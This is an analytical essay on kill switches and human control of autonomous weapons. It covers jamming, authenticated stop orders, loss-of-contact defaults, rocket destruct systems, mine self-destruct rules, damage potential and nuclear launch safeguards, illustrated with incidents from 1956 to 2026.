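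Time alone does not explain the results, since the captain of the Vincennes had about 25 times as long as the crew over Kosovo. People need some minimum time, because nobody can assess a target in half a second, but above that minimum, those who succeeded had a quick way to check the computer's output. The officer over Kosovo looked at a picture, and the Americans in 1979 and 1980 asked whether any sensor had detected a missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol and a radio query that went unanswered, which seemed to confirm the symbol.

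People with a heavy workload may be unable to use good information. The Vincennes crew were fighting a surface battle while they tried to identify the airliner, whereas the officer over Kosovo was already watching the only relevant picture.

Training affects how people respond when they doubt a machine. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the computer, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. Petrov, by contrast, knew that the satellite system was new and might be wrong. Hawley recommends giving crews difficult cases until they know from experience when to trust the machine. Army practice made this harder, because crew members moved on before they became fully proficient.

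A person needs the authority to stop the weapon, but that authority does not help if they see no reason to use it. The officer in the F/A-18 case could have ended the engagement but apparently did not know there was an error to correct. Stopping the weapon can also endanger a crew who are defending themselves, and soldiers in that position will tend to believe the computer.

The table cannot show how often supervisors succeed, because it contains only a few famous cases and people are more likely to hear about a disaster or a narrow escape than about a routine correction. But the experiments also suggest that human supervision is unreliable, and Hawley, after more than 35 years with Patriot, considered it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still thought automation was essential against large missile attacks that would overwhelm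 human operators.

Technology and Society proposes that people choose the targets and the conditions for attacking them in advance, and that makers be required to prove that a weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. Deciding in advance gives people hours instead of seconds and suits fixed targets such as bridges, but it would not have saved the church in Kosovo.

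## Whether the stop order arrives and works

After a person decides to stop a weapon, the order has to reach it despite distance and enemy interference, then trigger a mechanism that works. Rockets, mines and test vehicles have carried such mechanisms for decades, so engineers have some experience of how they fail.

### Jamming and the radio link

A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise. In open air, the strength of a transmission falls with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the operator use similar antennas, the weapon receives

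noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)².

A drone that is 20 km from its operator's transmitter and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer receives a jamming signal 400 times as strong as the operator's. Armies place jammers near the things they want to protect, so the link tends to get worse as the drone approaches its target.

A stop order can get through more jamming than video can. Video may need a million bits a second, while a stop order could consist of 100 bits spread over a full second. With the same transmitter, each bit of the order would carry 10,000 times as much energy, so a suitable receiver could detect it through much stronger noise. An operator might therefore still be able to stop a drone after losing its video, but would no longer be able to see whether it needed to be stopped.

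Armies have responded by making drones less dependent on the link. According to War on the Rocks, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz has argued that the war in Ukraine showed the "necessity" of AI-enabled weapons where jamming can disrupt piloted ones. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar covered by Breaking Defense (2025), estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 670 drones to hit 100 targets without autonomous navigation and about 130 with it. The study adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect hits within a "reasonable radius".

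Those figures are for drones that steer themselves, which do not necessarily choose their own targets. Outlook India notes that a drone can resist jamming and still require an operator to approve the target. An army can therefore get much of the benefit of self-steering while a person chooses the target, but if the link then fails, nobody can cancel the attack. Some drones in Ukraine avoid this problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but the cable limits their range and can snap.

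### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently had no radio link to jam. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators said the drone, a cheap Russian model called the Molniya, carried a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The investigators believe a small Nvidia computer on board was meant to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there.

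The evidence that the drone had no radio link is stronger than the evidence that it chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas might follow a preset route. The evidence for autonomous targeting comes mainly from an unencrypted computer, in which the experts found pictures of the terrain and code indicating what the software had learned to recognise. Meduza's summary places this computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider describes computers from other drones. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings prove correct.

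On 1 July an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had already described a similar drone, a Molniya that attacked with only a camera and a computer on board, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак": "Флеш" виявив нову модифікацію російського дрона "Молнія* (2026). Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies the computer in a recovered Molniya as a different model from the Nvidia one. Russia may have been trying several versions, or one of the identifications may be wrong.

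If the findings are right, nobody could have recalled the drone, because it had no equipment to receive an order. But a working kill switch would probably not have saved the victims, because the operators had sent the drone to a petrol station on purpose and had no obvious reason to call it back.

Removing the radio also hides a drone from detectors that listen for control signals, Mediafax reports. This is a good reason to leave out the transmitter, but a receiver doesn't give the drone away, so designers could keep one for stop orders. The operator would then have to decide whether to stop the drone without any report of where it was or what it was about to attack.

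### Failing to stop, and stopping by mistake

A kill switch can fail to stop a faulty weapon, but it can also stop one that is working properly. The second kind of failure ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket on 25 May 2017. Safety officers terminated the flight about four minutes after launch because they had stopped receiving data from the rocket. The company's investigation found that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had misconfigured ground equipment.

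Protection against one of these failures can make the other more likely. Suppose a receiver misses 1 per cent of genuine stop orders, and on 1 mission in 10,000 it stops the weapon when nobody has sent an order. The weapon malfunctions on 1 mission in 1,000, and its operators always respond by sending an order. If several receivers fail independently, 100,000 missions would produce these averages:

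| Arrangement | Malfunctions not stopped | Sound weapons stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 | 10 |
| Two receivers, either of which can stop the weapon | 0.01 | 20 |
| Two receivers that must agree | 2 | 0.001 |
| Three receivers, any two of which must agree | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Three receivers are much better than one on both counts, but only if they fail independently. A jammer that covers their shared frequency will block all three. Designers would have to give them different frequencies or antennas, which adds weight and cost to a drone that an army wants to buy by the thousand.

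### Stop orders an enemy could imitate

An enemy who can imitate a stop order can stop the weapons. If 1,000 drones respond to the same unprotected message, an enemy could record it once and replay it to stop them all. The danger is greater if the link that carries the stop order also accepts new targets or boundaries, because an intruder could then redirect the drones.

Engineers can prevent this by having the weapon check who sent the order. The operator and the weapon share a secret number, called a key. The operator's equipment combines the key with the message to calculate a short code, and the weapon obeys only if it calculates the same code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy who made ten guesses a second for an hour would have about 1 chance in 120,000 of finding the right one. Each message also includes the time or a serial number, so the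 weapon can recognize and reject a recording of an old message.

Every check on whether a stop order is genuine adds a way for a genuine order to fail. The crew may have an expired key, or the weapon's clock may have drifted, as the Patriot missile system's did. An allied unit that sees the weapon heading for a school may have no key.

The authentication code also makes the message longer, and a single wrong digit invalidates the whole message. If noise has a 1 per cent chance of changing each digit, an unprotected order of ten digits arrives intact about 90 per cent of the time, but an authenticated order of 100 digits only about 37 per cent of the time. Sending the longer order ten times raises the chance that at least one copy arrives intact to about 99 per cent, but adds some delay. Error-correcting codes can do better than simple repetition.

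Authentication does not protect a weapon from an authorised person who sends the wrong message. In June 2025 the US Navy was testing small drone boats in California, and support vessels were towing them out to sea with their autonomy switched off. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes Katrina Manson's account of what happened, from her book *Project Maven*. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that released the safety lock on its autonomous mode. The software then tried to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object while it was still tied to its towboat. The drone swung from side to side and capsized the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of the drone. He fell into the water, and the drone turned towards him. Another captain steered his vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out without serious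 injury, about three minutes after the drone had first moved.

Engineers then added a physical button to the boats to block such accidental commands, and made the boats display their mode prominently. The button makes it harder to start the autonomous mode by mistake without making it harder to stop. Designers could apply the same principle to authentication, with strict checks on orders to arm a weapon and lighter ones on orders to disarm it. This would suit a training area, but in battle an enemy would exploit the lighter checks. They would also conflict with American policy. In its memorandum of June 2026, the White House sought to prevent any adversary from being able to disable the AI on which American forces depend.

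### What a weapon does when contact is lost

Since the link will sometimes fail, designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does without it. They have four basic choices:

| Default | What it achieves | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not protect the target. | Nobody can stop a mistake. |
| Return | The owner recovers the weapon and can examine it. | The weapon needs accurate navigation, which the enemy may also disrupt, and may come back armed. |
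| Go inert | The attack ends. | An aircraft falls, a boat drifts, and the enemy may capture either. |
| Self-destruct | The enemy captures little, and no live explosive remains if the charge works. | The explosion and debris may hurt people, and a brief loss of contact destroys a sound weapon. |

If a weapon is set to do anything other than continue when it loses contact, heavy jamming can make an army lose many sound missions. Suppose an army flies 10,000 missions, the enemy jams 60 per cent of them, and the weapon malfunctions on 1 mission in 1,000 whether or not it is jammed. If the weapon continues after losing contact, six of the ten malfunctions happen where no stop order can reach it. If it goes inert, the army prevents those six but also loses almost 6,000 sound missions, or about 1,000 for each malfunction prevented. The enemy can then stop the weapons by jamming them, without the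 key to the kill switch, which gives it a strong reason to jam more.

A commander under pressure will probably accept the six malfunctions if the weapons are small and fly over a battlefield without civilians. The choice is harder near a town, where each malfunction could kill many people. An army could use a different default for each place, but somebody would have to select the right one before every flight.

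Designers also have to decide how long a silence counts as lost contact. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds and about 1.7 km in a minute. A five-second limit would end many missions because of brief gaps in the signal, such as when the drone passes behind a hill, but a one-minute limit would give a faulty drone time to reach and attack something.

A communications link can fail for many weapons at once, even without enemy interference. In August 2025 an outage of the Starlink satellite network left about two dozen unmanned vessels drifting off California for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, which draws on a Reuters report. Starlink advertises average availability above 99.9 per cent, but even 99.9 per cent would allow almost nine hours without service a year, and boats that rely on the same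 network may all lose it at the same time.

### Drone boats that stopped

Going inert is safer for a boat than for an aircraft, because a boat floats, but Navy tests in 2025 showed that it still has risks. In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril software when some of them rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at more than a dozen. The idled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore.

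Idling may have been the right response to a software fault, since the boats that could not follow their orders did not wander off. But four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected and checked. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed and that such exercises are the right place for problems to appear.

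A stopped machine is safe only if everything around it, including other machines, can avoid it. In another test that summer, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it, according to a Reuters report carried by Taiwan News. A source with direct knowledge blamed both this collision and the towboat's capsizing on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software.

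In July 2026, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Navy drove the same type of boat that had capsized the towboat into a retired warship. The boat carried an explosive warhead and worked as designed, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). This is evidence that the boat can carry out an attack, but much weaker evidence that an operator could have called the attack off.

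### Destruct systems on rockets

Launch ranges have the strictest rules for stopping a machine in flight. If a rocket leaves its safe path, a safety officer or an automatic system ends the flight, usually by firing explosive charges that break open the rocket's tanks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 450 launch rules, adopted in 2020, require the most demanding class of these systems to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence.

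Showing this by testing complete systems would take about 3,000 successes in a row, as with the drone flights calculated earlier. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so engineers rely on component tests, analysis and duplicate parts. A rocket might carry two identical destruct chains, each with its own receiver, battery and charge, and each able to destroy the rocket alone. If each chain works 97 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 0.09 per cent of the time, which meets the standard. Showing that one chain works 97 per cent of the time takes only 99 tests without a failure. Assuming independence therefore avoids about 2,900 tests, but the assumption may be wrong, because identical chains can share a design flaw.

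In December 1956 the US Air Force launched a Snark, a winged missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, on a test flight from Cape Canaveral. J. P. Anderson recounts in *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) that the missile left its planned course, did not respond to the destruct order and flew on towards Brazil. A farmer there reportedly found wreckage in the early 1980s.

On its first flight, on 20 April 2023, SpaceX's complete Starship rocket lost control over the Gulf of Mexico. Its automatic system gave the destruct command, which, according to SpaceX, "fired all detonators as expected". But the rocket kept tumbling and did not break up until about 40 seconds later, by Elon Musk's estimate. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether the detonators fired. SpaceX improved the system and tested it again before the next flight. A drone flying at 100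 km/h would travel 1.1 km in 40 seconds, so a weapon's designers have to measure the time until the danger ends, not just the time until the mechanism operates.

If a weapon's stop mechanism did meet the rocket standard, it would rarely be the least reliable step in stopping the weapon. If operators noticed a malfunction and decided to act in time in 80 per cent of cases, they would stop fewer than 80 per cent of malfunctions, even if every stop order reached the weapon.

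### Mines and submunitions that destroy themselves

Built-in stops avoid the link altogether, and one treaty already sets numerical limits for them. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1996, covers mines and similar devices. Its technical annex deals with anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
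- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

Of 1,000 scattered mines, up to 100 are allowed to survive a failure of the self-destruct mechanism, but only one may remain active after the backup as well. The backup must therefore work on at least 99 of those 100. If the same fault tends to disable both mechanisms, a backup that works 99 per cent of the time in ordinary mines will not be good enough.

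The protocol defines self-deactivation as the permanent exhaustion of a part that the mine needs, such as a battery. Its advantage over every mechanism described so far is that it doesn't require a signal, a sensor or a program. But a deactivated mine still contains explosive, and 120 days would be far too long for a drone that can kill within minutes. The protocol is useful to designers of autonomous weapons mainly as an example of a measurable rule, which the American directive on such weapons lacks.

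Reliability figures from tests can be badly wrong in war. The M85 is an Israeli submunition, a small bomb that an artillery shell or rocket scatters with many others. It should explode on impact, and if it does not, a self-destruct device should destroy it shortly afterwards. Its supporters claimed that no more than about 1 per cent remained unexploded. Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006, and King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined the evidence on the ground. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, published by Norwegian People's Aid, reports that about 10 per cent failed, leaving unexploded bombs for civilians to find.

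The self-destruct device was part of the same fuze as the main firing mechanism, so both could fail if a submunition never armed properly. Conditions also vary more on battlefields than on test ranges, and a submunition may fall through branches, hit soft ground or land at an odd angle.

With a similar gap, a drone's kill switch would fail to stop ten times as many malfunctions as expected from its tests, and the army might not find out until it had flown many missions.

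The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts certain munitions only if they have specific physical features, however low their claimed failure rate. These features include having fewer than ten submunitions, each with an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself.

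## How the argument changes with the weapon's destructive power

A stop mechanism that fails one time in ten might be good enough for a drone carrying a grenade, but nobody would accept it on a nuclear missile. Even if we doubt the software equally in both weapons, a malfunctioning missile can do far more harm.

### What damage potential consists of

Damage potential, Scharre's term for the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, has five parts:

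- The hazard of each attack, which depends on the warhead, the kind of target and who is nearby.
- The delay between the start of the failure and its correction.
- The speed at which the weapon attacks.
- The amount of ammunition it carries.
- Its reach, which affects how many wrong targets it can find.

A kill switch shortens only the delay. Designers and commanders determine the other four parts before launch.

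Scharre shows how much these parts matter by comparing four weapons that home in on enemy radars with the same seeker. Two are real: the HARM, an American missile, and the Israeli Harpy, which circles an area until it finds a radar and dives into it. The other two are imaginary drones that fire missiles and return to base, and one of them needs an operator's approval for each target. Suppose a fault makes the seeker mistake friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones.

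| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong attacks after one launch |
|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | At most one, near the target a person chose |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | At most one, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that needs approval | Many hours | Probably one, after which the operator can refuse further targets |
| Drone that chooses its own targets | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

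The Harpy can search for more than 30 times as long as the HARM, so it is more likely to find a wrong target even if its warhead is no bigger. After the first mistake, operators can stop launching either weapon, but they may be unable to recall Harpies already flying. The fourth weapon could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

A reusable drone can also patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. Nobody would send a Harpy on patrol, because it cannot come back. If a patrolling drone attacks a genuine enemy radar that its commanders meant to leave alone, it could start a war, so the size of its warhead is a poor measure of the harm it can do.

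### Why the evidence runs out

Suppose, for illustration, that a government requires a weapon's malfunctions to cause fewer than one death per 100 uses on average. If a malfunction would kill D people, its probability p must satisfy p × D < 0.01. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p trials without a malfunction, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to D.

| People a malfunction could kill | Probability must be below | Faultless trials needed |
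|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

An army could carry out 3,000 drone flights, but 300 million trials would take about 570 years at one a minute. The most destructive weapons are also the hardest to test realistically, so the evidence tends to be weakest for the weapons that must meet the strictest requirement.

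A kill switch could in principle close much of this gap. Suppose a weapon that could kill a million people malfunctions once in 100,000 uses, and its kill switch works in 999 of 1,000 malfunctions. The chance of an unstopped malfunction is then 1 in 100 million, and engineers could test the weapon and the switch separately, with about 300,000 trials for the weapon and 3,000 for the switch. But they would test the switch on weapons that are working properly, and it may fail more often when a weapon malfunctions. If it fails in 1 of 100 real malfunctions, the chance of an unstopped malfunction is 1 in 10 million, ten times the limit.

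### A fleet with one fault

Small weapons become more like large ones when an army launches many at once with the same software. Scharre therefore advises armed forces to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. A thousand drones that could each wrongly kill 10 people could together kill 10,000. To keep expected deaths from the whole launch below 0.01, the chance of a malfunction must be below 1 in a million.

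How hard this is to show depends on whether the drones fail independently. If they do, each flight is a separate trial, and 3,000 launches of the 1,000-drone fleet provide the 3 million trials needed. If a shared fault makes all the drones fail in the same circumstances, each launch of the fleet counts as only one trial. The army would then need 3 million launches, or 3 billion flights.

When drones fail separately, the army also has a chance to ground the rest after the first wrong attack, but with a shared fault, all of them may attack before anyone understands the problem. Commanders can reduce this danger by launching in smaller groups. If they send 50 drones at a time and wait for the results, a shared fault could kill 500 people before commanders stop the launches, instead of 10,000. But they would lose some of the advantage of a mass attack and would still need a way to find out what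 each group had hit.

### Always and never

Governments want their nuclear weapons always to launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma, as War on the Rocks explains. These demands conflict because a lock or stop mechanism that prevents a wrongful launch can also block a lawful one. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, wrote that the American commands had "been asked to do the impossible", in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

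Even the "always" half is difficult to measure. The United States tests whether crews receive launch orders and act on them. But it does not combine the results with its figures for weapon reliability, so the overall probability that an order would succeed is unknown, according to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

The best-known safeguard for the "never" half, the permissive action link, works before launch. This lock prevents a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a disobedient crew cannot use the weapon. The United States first put these locks on its nuclear weapons overseas in the 1960s, when it already had 20,000 nuclear weapons. In 1990 the thousands of nuclear weapons on its naval vessels still had no such locks. A later article in War on the Rocks describes them on submarine-launched missiles.

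These locks do not protect against a mistaken order. An American launch order contains the codes that crews need to unlock the weapons (Blair, 2020, *Loose Cannons*). If a false warning persuades a president to launch, the order will still unlock them.

### Frankel's proposal to destroy missiles in flight

The physicist Sherman Frankel wanted a second safeguard that would work after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) pointed out that safety officers could already blow up test missiles that went off course, but operational nuclear missiles had no such mechanism. Yet in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that, if one of their weapons was involved in an accident, they would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon". Frankel searched military and industry archives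 and asked former officials, but found no official study of how to do this in flight.

His system would work in five steps:

1. Satellites or sensors near the silos detect the launch.
2. The information goes to a control centre.
3. People with the authority to order a launch decide whether this one was legitimate.
4. If it was not, satellites relay a secret destruct code to the missile.
5. The launching country tells the target country what has happened and where to look.

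The third step could easily last longer than the few minutes that a missile's engines burn. Frankel therefore proposed destroying most missiles later, high above the Earth, before the warheads re-entered the atmosphere. He calculated that a satellite transmitter would need no more than 12 watts, about as much as an LED light bulb. The code would be a random number too long for an enemy to guess in the few attempts the receiver allowed.

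The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead and let it fall, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate. An ordinary explosion might not convince that country, because a dishonest government could fake one and leave the warhead intact. Frankel suggested setting off the warhead itself in space at very low power, since other countries' satellites could detect the X-rays. A cruise missile could turn towards empty ocean and climb high enough for radar to detect it.

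### Why commanders resisted

Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, refused to put destruct charges on its operational missiles. It feared that the Soviets might blow them all up in flight, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. Strategic Air Command's commander, General Thomas Power, warned that agents with the right knowledge could turn the weapons into duds. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were "implacably opposed" to locks and uncomfortable with destruct systems, mainly because both would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. If they had to choose, they tended to prefer the destruct system, which would not prevent a captain from firing.

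These fears were reasonable. A stolen set of destruct codes could disable many missiles at once, even if each mechanism was very reliable. Frankel proposed dividing the codes among several centres to reduce this risk. If any three of five centres could reconstruct a code, for example, spies in two centres could not obtain it, and an attack that destroyed two would not block its use. Frankel also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct mechanism. A president who had irrevocably decided to go to war could send it to make stolen destruct codes useless.

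The disable code meets the main military objection, but it removes the protection during a deliberate launch. If leaders launched because of a false warning, nobody could reverse the decision. Frankel therefore would not have used the disable code for a launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles before the enemy's have landed. The destruct system would then give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real.

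That extra time could also tempt leaders to launch sooner. Frankel acknowledged that a president might use such a system to "play chicken", though he thought it unlikely. A destruct system that works 95 per cent of the time would leave only one in 20 mistaken launches unstopped, but that benefit would disappear if leaders became 20 times as likely to launch on a doubtful warning. An opponent who saw the missiles coming might also retaliate before anyone destroyed them.

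American safeguards still focus on the period before the president authorises a launch, according to War on the Rocks. No nuclear-armed state has announced that it has installed Frankel's system on its operational missiles. The old objection is stronger now because computer intrusion is a greater worry than it was in 1990.

### Promises of human control

Governments have instead promised that people will decide whether to launch. France, Britain and the United States made this promise in 2022. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) reports. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that it supports the same principle, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

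The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept rules written by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, and they objected to its vague wording, according to the Russian news site Pravda.Ru (*Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*). A year later the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

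The US and China gave conflicting accounts of the latest summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, held in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's official news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In a joint declaration issued that day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI (People's Daily Online's *Full text* (2026)).

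None of these promises would stop a missile after launch, and a person who relies on a faulty warning can still make the wrong decision. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* therefore proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of nuclear power stations. Such a limit would be clearer than a promise of human control, but governments could not verify a very low limit by trials. They would have to combine estimates for sensors, software and people, and find evidence that these do not fail together. The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that nuclear command systems need guarantees about their worst behaviour, not just good average performance.

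Some leaders might not want to be able to call off an attack, because a threat is more convincing if nobody can withdraw it. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens a story in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that when a machine would carry out the threat, the citizens were over 13 per cent more likely to believe it and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to favour giving up Estonia's defence. The effect was moderate, as most participants did not change their position, but it gives a government a reason to leave out a kill switch or claim it has none.

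### Whether nuclear weapons are safer than the arithmetic suggests

Someone might object that the table of trials exaggerates the nuclear danger, because an army may use thousands of drones a month, whereas nuclear weapons are few and closely guarded, and only the highest authorities can order their use. No government has let AI decide whether to launch them, so a software error would normally have to mislead people before it could cause an attack.

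Each of these protections has limits. The United States kept more than 500 long-range missiles with over 1,000 warheads on alert, according to *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021). The longer such missiles stay on alert, the more likely it is that at least one will launch by accident. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accidental launch, and these chances were independent, 500 missiles would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one such launch in 30 years.

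Guards also make mistakes. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know about, and ground staff did not discover them until the next day. In a crisis, some states may loosen control on purpose. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

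According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, the American procedure for authorising a nuclear launch has to let the president respond quickly, because a missile from the other side of the world can reach the United States in 30 minutes and one from a nearby submarine in 15. Blair wrote that the system's designers meant it to enable a fast launch, not to block one. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American submarine missile on Russian radar. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, and he discussed a response with his commanders before they identified the rocket as harmless.

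Nobody has fired a nuclear weapon by accident since 1945, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the present safeguards work. If the yearly chance of an accidental launch has stayed the same throughout, 81 years without one show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that this chance is below about 1 in 27.

### When holding fire costs lives

Damage potential measures the harm from a wrongful attack, but a weapon can also fail by doing nothing, as critics feared the SDI missile shield would. If a shield fails to fire, the enemy's missiles cause the deaths, and people are no worse off than without a shield unless they took greater risks because they trusted it. A missile launched by mistake causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Whether a weapon needs a kill switch therefore depends on more than the size of the possible disaster.

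More than 30 countries have defences that can fire at incoming missiles unless a person intervenes. Suppose a warship with a crew of 200 faces a missile attack on 1 patrol in 1,000, and that without a defence the attack would destroy the ship and kill everyone on board. A defence that works 90 per cent of the time saves an average of 0.18 lives per patrol. If it also wrongly destroys an airliner carrying 200 people on 1 patrol in 10,000, it kills an average of 0.02 people per patrol.

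Requiring approval for every shot might halve the number of wrong attacks, which would save an average of 0.01 lives per patrol. But if the delay reduced the defence's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent, an average of 0.02 more people would die per patrol, twice as many as the approvals saved. This calculation gives equal weight to the lives of sailors and airline passengers, although many people think a navy should accept more risk to its own crews to protect civilians.

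The balance is different for a nuclear missile intended for retaliation. By the time a country has reason to fire it, the missile can no longer prevent the first attack. It is valuable mainly because it makes an enemy expect retaliation, and a small chance that it will fail to launch barely weakens that expectation. A mistaken launch, however, could kill millions. This favours a stop mechanism even if it occasionally disables a missile that should have worked, provided that no enemy can use it to disable most of the country's missiles at once.

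### Normal accidents and their critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small faults to combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means one failure leads to the next before people can intervene.

His main example was the Three Mile Island accident. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Within 13 seconds, the shut valve and the stuck valve had undermined the plant's emergency cooling and pressure release. This matters for kill switches because a stop mechanism is another part that can fail.

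One outside event can also defeat many safeguards at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If the generators failed independently, each with a 1 per cent chance, 12 would fail together in roughly one in 10²³ emergencies.

Critics of Perrow's theory point to high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems for years with few accidents. These organisations train people thoroughly, stay alert to possible failures and learn from near misses. Scharre gives the example of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, but he points out that Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones.

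Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. Scharre mentions a Chatham House report that counted 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons came close to being used. Supporters of Perrow can cite these incidents as repeated, unexpected failures of the system, while his critics can answer that people stopped the danger every time. The count cannot settle the dispute because nobody knows how likely each incident was to end in an attack.

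The word "unavoidable" can also mislead, because an unavoidable accident may be a long way off. Any event with a constant yearly chance above zero will almost certainly happen eventually, but at 1 in 100 per year it takes about 69 years to reach even odds, and at 1 in a million it takes about 693,000. Perrow's theory does not give the yearly chance, and Scharre notes that designers often cannot predict it accurately for a complex system. The theory is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting when a particular weapon will fail.

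It suggests making weapons simpler and giving people more time between one failure and the next. India has long urged states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons ready to fire "may create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", according to the National Security Archive (2019). If crews needed several hours to prepare a missile, officers would have that long to discover that a warning was false. But an enemy would also have longer to destroy the missile on the ground, so governments that put "always" first keep some weapons ready to fire.
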